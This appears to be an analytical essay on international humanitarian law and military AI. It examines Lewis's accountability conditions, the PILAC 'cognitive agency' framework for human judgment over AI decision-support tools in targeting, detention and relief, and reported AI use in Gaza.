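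The enemy's health ministry would at first see only that a hospital network had stopped working. The cause might be a technical fault, a criminal gang or the army. To meet Lewis's conditions, the ministry's lawyers would have to discover that a strike had taken place and attribute it to the army's State. They would also have to find out whether that State had joined Additional Protocol I or was bound by the same rule under customary law. If they then established a breach, they could seek a remedy in court or through confidential diplomatic contacts.

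Lewis's conditions apply to the use of AI itself as well as to the people examining it. The use must be "susceptible" to being discerned, attributed and assessed by humans, and it must be possible to determine the injury and make full reparation for it. An operation designed to be untraceable would arguably fail this test even if no outsider tried to trace it. The 2022 chapter concludes that people must also be able to "administer" the use, a word that does not appear in the corresponding sentence of the 2021 chapter. A note in the 2021 chapter links that term to human oversight, control or judgment during an operation. Software that entirely excludes people would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

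The main threat to these conditions is what Lewis calls a "double black box". The inner box is the difficulty of explaining what the software did, and the outer box is the military secrecy that keeps outsiders from looking. In the invented case, the army's records might show why the software struck that server, but the hospital's lawyers would never see them. Lewis observes that armed forces rarely disclose what data they use as a stand-in for legal criteria, such as whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. At most, they usually say in general terms that they respect the rules.

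An attacker can also build concealment into the tool. According to Haataja, Stuxnet made the infected computers appear to the plant's operators to be working normally. Researchers eventually found it, and press reports in 2012 linked it to the United States and Israel. Lewis does not say how soon outsiders must be able to discover a use, or how much evidence they need, so it is unclear whether Stuxnet was "susceptible" to discovery in his sense.

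States are likely to resist any reading that requires disclosure, as their position on countermeasures suggests. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a State takes to make another State stop a violation. The International Law Commission's articles call for notice beforehand, except in urgent cases. Schmitt reports that the States that have addressed the question oppose giving notice where it might spoil the operation or reveal sensitive capabilities.

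A narrower reading would be easier for States to accept. An army would have to keep records good enough for an investigator to reconstruct the strike, but would not have to publish them. This would make the software's behaviour easier to explain, but the records could remain secret, and outsiders would still depend on a court, a treaty or political pressure to obtain them.

### What the Court would need

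ICC prosecutors would have to connect the hospital's loss to a person, perhaps the engineer who wrote the tracing code, the commander who activated the software or the lawyer who cleared it. Under Lewis's conditions, the Court's staff and judges must be able to identify that person's conduct, decide whether the Court has jurisdiction, and judge whether the conduct and state of mind meet the definition of a crime. They must also be able to judge whether the person took part in a way the statute recognises, such as by aiding the crime or failing in their duties as a commander, and to impose a penalty if they establish guilt.

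Liivoja and Väljataga write that many people may influence how a cyber capability behaves, which makes it hard to say who committed the prohibited act. They see the requirement of intent as a second obstacle, since these people are more likely to have been negligent or reckless.

If nobody foresaw the damage to the hospital, the Court would probably acquit. An acquittal would be compatible with Lewis's conditions, which require that the judges be able to evaluate the conduct, not that they convict. After reading the commander's orders and the software's records, the judges might properly find that the commander lacked intent. The conditions would not be met if those records were missing or unintelligible, because the judges could not then distinguish a commander who knew the strike would disable the hospital from one who did not know it was there.

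## What a human must do when AI carries out part of a legal judgment

Lewis's chapters of 2021 and 2022 require humans to assess whether a use of AI is lawful, but do not specify how much of the assessment a machine may carry out. A commander who studies a program's estimate of civilian deaths for an hour and one who glances at it before approving a strike could both claim to have applied the law. In a January 2025 PILAC paper, Lewis and Sweeney try to distinguish these cases. They start from the premise that only humans have the legal capacity to administer a State's obligations, and add that those humans must arguably exercise "cognitive agency" when they do so.

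### What cognitive agency means

An obligation under IHL requires certain mental tasks, such as estimating the civilian harm an attack will cause. Lewis and Sweeney call these cognitive tasks. They define cognitive agency as a "conscientious and intentional operation of mind" by which people with authority to act for the State carry out those tasks.

"Conscientious" means the person acts with an awareness of the obligation. "Intentional" means the person intends, in good faith, to see the obligation performed. "Implementing the execution" of the tasks means ensuring that each one is done to a sufficient standard. A task may be done by a human unaided or, where the law permits, by a human relying on an AI tool or by the tool itself. Mental work alone is not enough, since a civilian thinking hard about whether to flee a battle is not performing a State's obligation.

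Cognitive agency is part of how a State performs its obligation, and it differs from the criminal intent that a war crime requires. A commander who approves a strike without reading the estimate may not want to cause excessive harm, and so may commit no crime, but the State would arguably have failed to perform its obligation.

Cognitive agency is harder to separate from moral agency, because deciding whether harm is "excessive" is partly a value judgment. Lewis and Sweeney consider treating moral agency as something separate that the law arguably reserves to natural persons. They instead make the value judgment an integral part of cognitive agency, which they think better reflects the structure of the legal rules. As a result, the paper doesn't clearly reserve the value judgment to humans, because it leaves open which cognitive tasks AI may perform.

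The paper concedes that "cognitive agency" is not a recognised legal term and that "agency" may have no precise equivalent in many languages, but maintains that it is describing existing law in new words. It offers less support for this second premise than for its first, for which it cites a military manual and many statements by governments. It deduces the second mainly from the theory behind the law and from how the law is meant to work. A State could accept every rule of IHL and still deny that the rules require cognitive agency.

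### Eight tasks in one strike

Lewis and Sweeney work out the cognitive tasks for two obligations. One is the rule of proportionality in attack.

A hypothetical strike illustrates these tasks. An enemy team is flying attack drones from the ground floor of an apartment building to hit a supply road. The commander is considering bombing the building and uses a decision-support tool, which is software that provides information or recommendations but does not fire weapons. The tool combines phone signals with aerial footage. It estimates that 12 civilians are upstairs and that each has a one-in-three chance of being killed, so it displays an expected toll of four deaths. But it cannot detect phones in the basement, where 20 people were sleeping, according to an aid worker's report the day before.

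| Cognitive task | In the invented strike |
|---|---|
| Gather information on civilians in the area at that time | The tool counts 12 and misses 20 |
| Gather information on civilian objects | The tool maps the apartments and a nearby clinic |
| Gather information on the military advantage and evaluate it | Intelligence staff judge how badly the drones threaten the road |
| Consider whether the information is good enough | Staff should ask what the tool cannot detect |
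| Work out the expected civilian harm | The tool calculates four deaths |
| Judge what harm would be excessive | The commander |
| Compare the expected harm with the advantage | The commander |
| Refrain from any attack that may be excessive | The commander |

The tool does most of the work of counting civilians, mapping buildings and predicting deaths, but its results are useful only if staff check the information properly. If they follow up the aid worker's report and find that people in the basement have a 50% chance of dying, the expected number of deaths rises from four to 14.

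Neither number is enough to decide whether the harm is excessive. If the drone team is about to withdraw, four deaths may be too many. If it is about to cut off a trapped battalion's only road, a reasonable commander might accept four deaths and refuse 14. The army could program the tool to approve any strike with fewer than five expected deaths, but then whoever chose that limit would have made the value judgment without knowing anything about this building or this drone team.

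Suppose the commander sees that the figure of four is under the limit and approves the strike at once. Lewis and Sweeney write that "rubber stamping" an AI output would arguably not count as cognitive agency, because it lacks an adequate operation of mind. The commander may know the rule and mean well, but nobody has made sure that the information was good enough or weighed the deaths against what this particular strike would achieve.

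The argument is weaker if the basement was empty and a careful commander would also have approved the attack. Lewis and Sweeney hold that a failure to exercise cognitive agency "would contribute to a breach", but the rule forbids only attacks that may be expected to cause excessive harm, and this was not one. Their view fits better with the duty to take precautions. As they point out, Additional Protocol I addresses part of that duty to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which suggests that particular people have to do the thinking. A commander who checks nothing could breach that duty even if the strike turns out well.

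A well-tested AI tool may give commanders a fuller picture of where civilians are, so refusing to use it is not necessarily safer. Australia's military manual calls for the "best possible intelligence" on civilians before an attack. Lewis and Sweeney accept that, in some situations, one might argue that commanders ought to use AI for some of these tasks.

The paper's other example is the detention of foreign civilians on a warring State's own territory under the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949. The paper again lists eight tasks. Officials must define what threatens the State's security, determine who is a protected person, and gather information. They must also determine whether the person belongs to a group that aims to cause disturbances, is engaged in espionage or sabotage, or otherwise seriously endangers security. They must then decide whether internment is absolutely necessary and,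 if so, reconsider the decision at least twice a year. Software that searches messages for links to saboteurs could help with several of these tasks. But even an accurate risk score does not show that internment is necessary if regular reporting to the police would be enough, and a board does not reconsider a decision merely by reading the same score every six months.

### The questions left to States

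Lewis and Sweeney do not say which of these tasks AI may perform. Nor do they say what a commander must actually do to reach the required state of mind. They put two questions to States instead:

1. May the humans responsible for a specific obligation rely on AI in carrying out one or more of the cognitive tasks it demands?
2. If so, under what circumstances and conditions can they do so and still exercise the required operation of mind?

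They expect States' answers to vary widely. At one end, a State might hold that only humans may perform the tasks, with no reliance on AI, which would rule out even the tool's count of the civilians upstairs. At the other, a State might allow extensive reliance on AI subject to conditions. In between, a State could leave most tasks to humans or reserve particular kinds for them. For instance, it might let the tool predict deaths but insist that the commander alone judge what is excessive. A State could also answer differently for different obligations.

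Because the framework fits all these positions, governments that disagree can use the same terms, but it constrains them very little. Two States could both endorse cognitive agency while one bans the tool and the other lets it recommend strikes. The main limit they would share is the ban on rubber-stamping, and how much that excludes depends on what counts as "adequate" thought.

PILAC has presented the framework to diplomats who might answer the questions. According to Harvard Law School, more than 90 diplomats from dozens of States attended a workshop that PILAC organised with the African Union's legal counsel at Egypt's UN mission in New York on 28 February 2025. Lewis and Naz Modirzadeh, PILAC's founding director, drew extensively on the paper to teach the rules on attacks and detention. Modirzadeh said the aim was open inquiry. The school reported commitments to further dialogue, but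 no State's answer to either question.

### AI in humanitarian relief

In July 2026 PILAC applied the framework to relief and protection work that IHL regulates, a less familiar use of AI. In *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, Lewis and Wiheba (2026) asked whether States may appropriately rely on AI for this work. They found relatively few public examples of States doing so extensively. They want legal advisers to form views before pressure to buy and deploy such systems leaves little time to reflect.

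The method has five steps. A State first identifies the obligation and its humanitarian purpose, then the cognitive tasks involved, then the role AI would play in them. It then asks whether relying on AI would support or undermine that purpose, and whether a legally responsible human could still exercise sufficient cognitive agency. The question about purpose goes beyond legality. For example, a program might deliver more food per truck but direct it away from people whose needs are poorly recorded.

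One example from the PILAC work is facial recognition at sites where officials hand out aid. The application compares each face with a database of registered people and returns a match, a non-match or an uncertain result. It might reduce duplicate claims, but it might also make more errors for some groups than for others, and someone could later use the data for surveillance or targeting. International humanitarian law forbids adverse distinction in relief, so officials must be able to recognise when someone should receive aid despite a non-match. If the application failed to recognise 1 per cent of 10,000 eligible people, 100 people would depend on an official with the time and authority to overrule it.

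The other example is a model that forecasts hunger and suggests delivery routes. Lewis and Wiheba point out that an officer might treat its output as background information, as a recommendation to follow unless there is reason not to, or as decisive. The more weight the officer gives the output in practice, the more the officer needs to understand its limits and be able to challenge it.

They reach no categorical answer, because the obligations, tools and settings differ too much. But they make the test more practical by listing things a State can examine, such as how strongly the outputs influence decisions, what training officials receive and how they document their work. They also ask whether the human "remains capable" of exercising sufficient cognitive agency. That wording could weaken the test if a State read it alone, since an official who can challenge the software may never do so.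 The 2025 paper requires the human to actually exercise cognitive agency.

### Other views of decision-support tools

Some legal scholars argue that software should not recommend whether an attack is proportionate, because that judgment depends on context, compares things that have no common measure, and requires someone to value human life. They say a machine-learning system's output is based on how closely each case resembles earlier data. They object less to tools that only supply information, though they warn that errors, bias and opacity in these tools can also shape a commander's reasoning.

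The point about earlier data is weaker now that language models can take in a detailed account of a particular case. The point about valuing life does not depend on the technology, and it is a reason to let only people judge whether harm is "excessive". It does not rule out a commander consulting an AI recommendation as a second opinion. In the invented strike, a warning that the expected harm looked excessive might prompt the staff to check the basement, but a reassuring recommendation might stop them from checking.

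*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) also divides the work into parts, but for the duty to verify targets. The parts are legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. This division is useful because a tool might be good at finding a particular phone but poor at determining whether its owner is a fighter.

The sharpest disagreement is over Israel's use of such tools in Gaza. *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, by Mimran, says that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) use AI systems only in the early, intelligence-gathering phase. It says that a trained analyst must identify each target and an authorised officer must approve it. Legal advisers and others later review the target, according to the paper, and only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Mimran has worked as a legal adviser in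 Israel's justice ministry and, in the reserves, advised the IDF on operations. Mimran, Pacholska and colleagues had argued earlier, in *Beyond The Headlines* (2024), that much of the criticism rests on misunderstandings of how armed forces work and what AI tools can do.

Under PILAC's test, what each person approving a target does matters more than how many people approve it. Three officers who all rely on the same output may add nothing to it. In the report on Lavender that described 20-second checks, +972 also wrote that the IDF tolerated a misidentification rate of about 10 per cent. At that rate, a list of 1,000 people would contain about 100 mistakes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. An officer could check all 1,000 people in under six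 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 500 hours at half an hour each. If the reports are accurate, the procedure Mimran describes could be formally in place and still leave officers too little time to exercise cognitive agency.

Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, also see the main problem as how armies use these systems. They think Lavender could in principle pass a legal weapons review, but that the speed and volume of its output make compliance difficult.

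The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched in 2023, puts more of the burden on institutions. Its *Responsible by Design* (2025) calls for engineers to build systems so that humans keep ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions, and for armed forces to train people to exercise informed judgment. It also describes how that judgment can fail when people accept a system's output uncritically, hand over their thinking to it, or lose the skill to assess proportionality unaided. An early estimate of casualties can also skew later judgments, even after new information contradicts it.

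This last effect, known as anchoring, is a problem for PILAC's definition. A commander who first saw the figure of four deaths might revise it to eight on hearing about the basement, when the evidence supported 14. The commander would have been aware of the law and acted in good faith, but the estimate would still be badly wrong. Only the requirement to ensure that each task meets a "sufficient standard" addresses this, and Lewis and Sweeney do not say what that standard is. GC REAIM's focus on design and training therefore adds something the 2025 paper largely lacks.

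### Checking the test from outside

An investigator can't observe an operation of mind directly and would have to infer it from evidence, such as how long the commander spent on the decision, which data they opened and whether they ever rejected the tool's advice. Such evidence can show the absence of cognitive agency more easily than its presence. Twenty seconds is too short to weigh a strike on an apartment building, but a commander who leaves a file open for an hour may not have read it.

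Patterns across many decisions would be more informative. If a tool is known to be wrong one time in ten and officers accept all 500 of its recommendations, they have probably let through about 50 errors. An investigator could reach that conclusion without knowing what any officer was thinking. But the army holds the records, and military secrecy, the outer layer of Lewis's "double black box", usually keeps them from outsiders. Assaad and Dorsey want designers to make systems explainable and auditable from the start, which would help inspectors only if they already had access.

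Lewis's 2022 chapter requires that outsiders be able to assess whether a use of AI was lawful. If cognitive agency is also a condition of legality, an army would arguably have to record how its officers reached a judgment as well as what they decided. Commanders could come to sign a statement that they "considered proportionality" without having done so. Better evidence would be a commander's own estimate of the civilian harm, written before seeing the tool's figure, with an explanation of any later change. Writing the estimate first would also reduce anchoring on the tool's figure, but it would take time, and the army may have bought the tool to save time.
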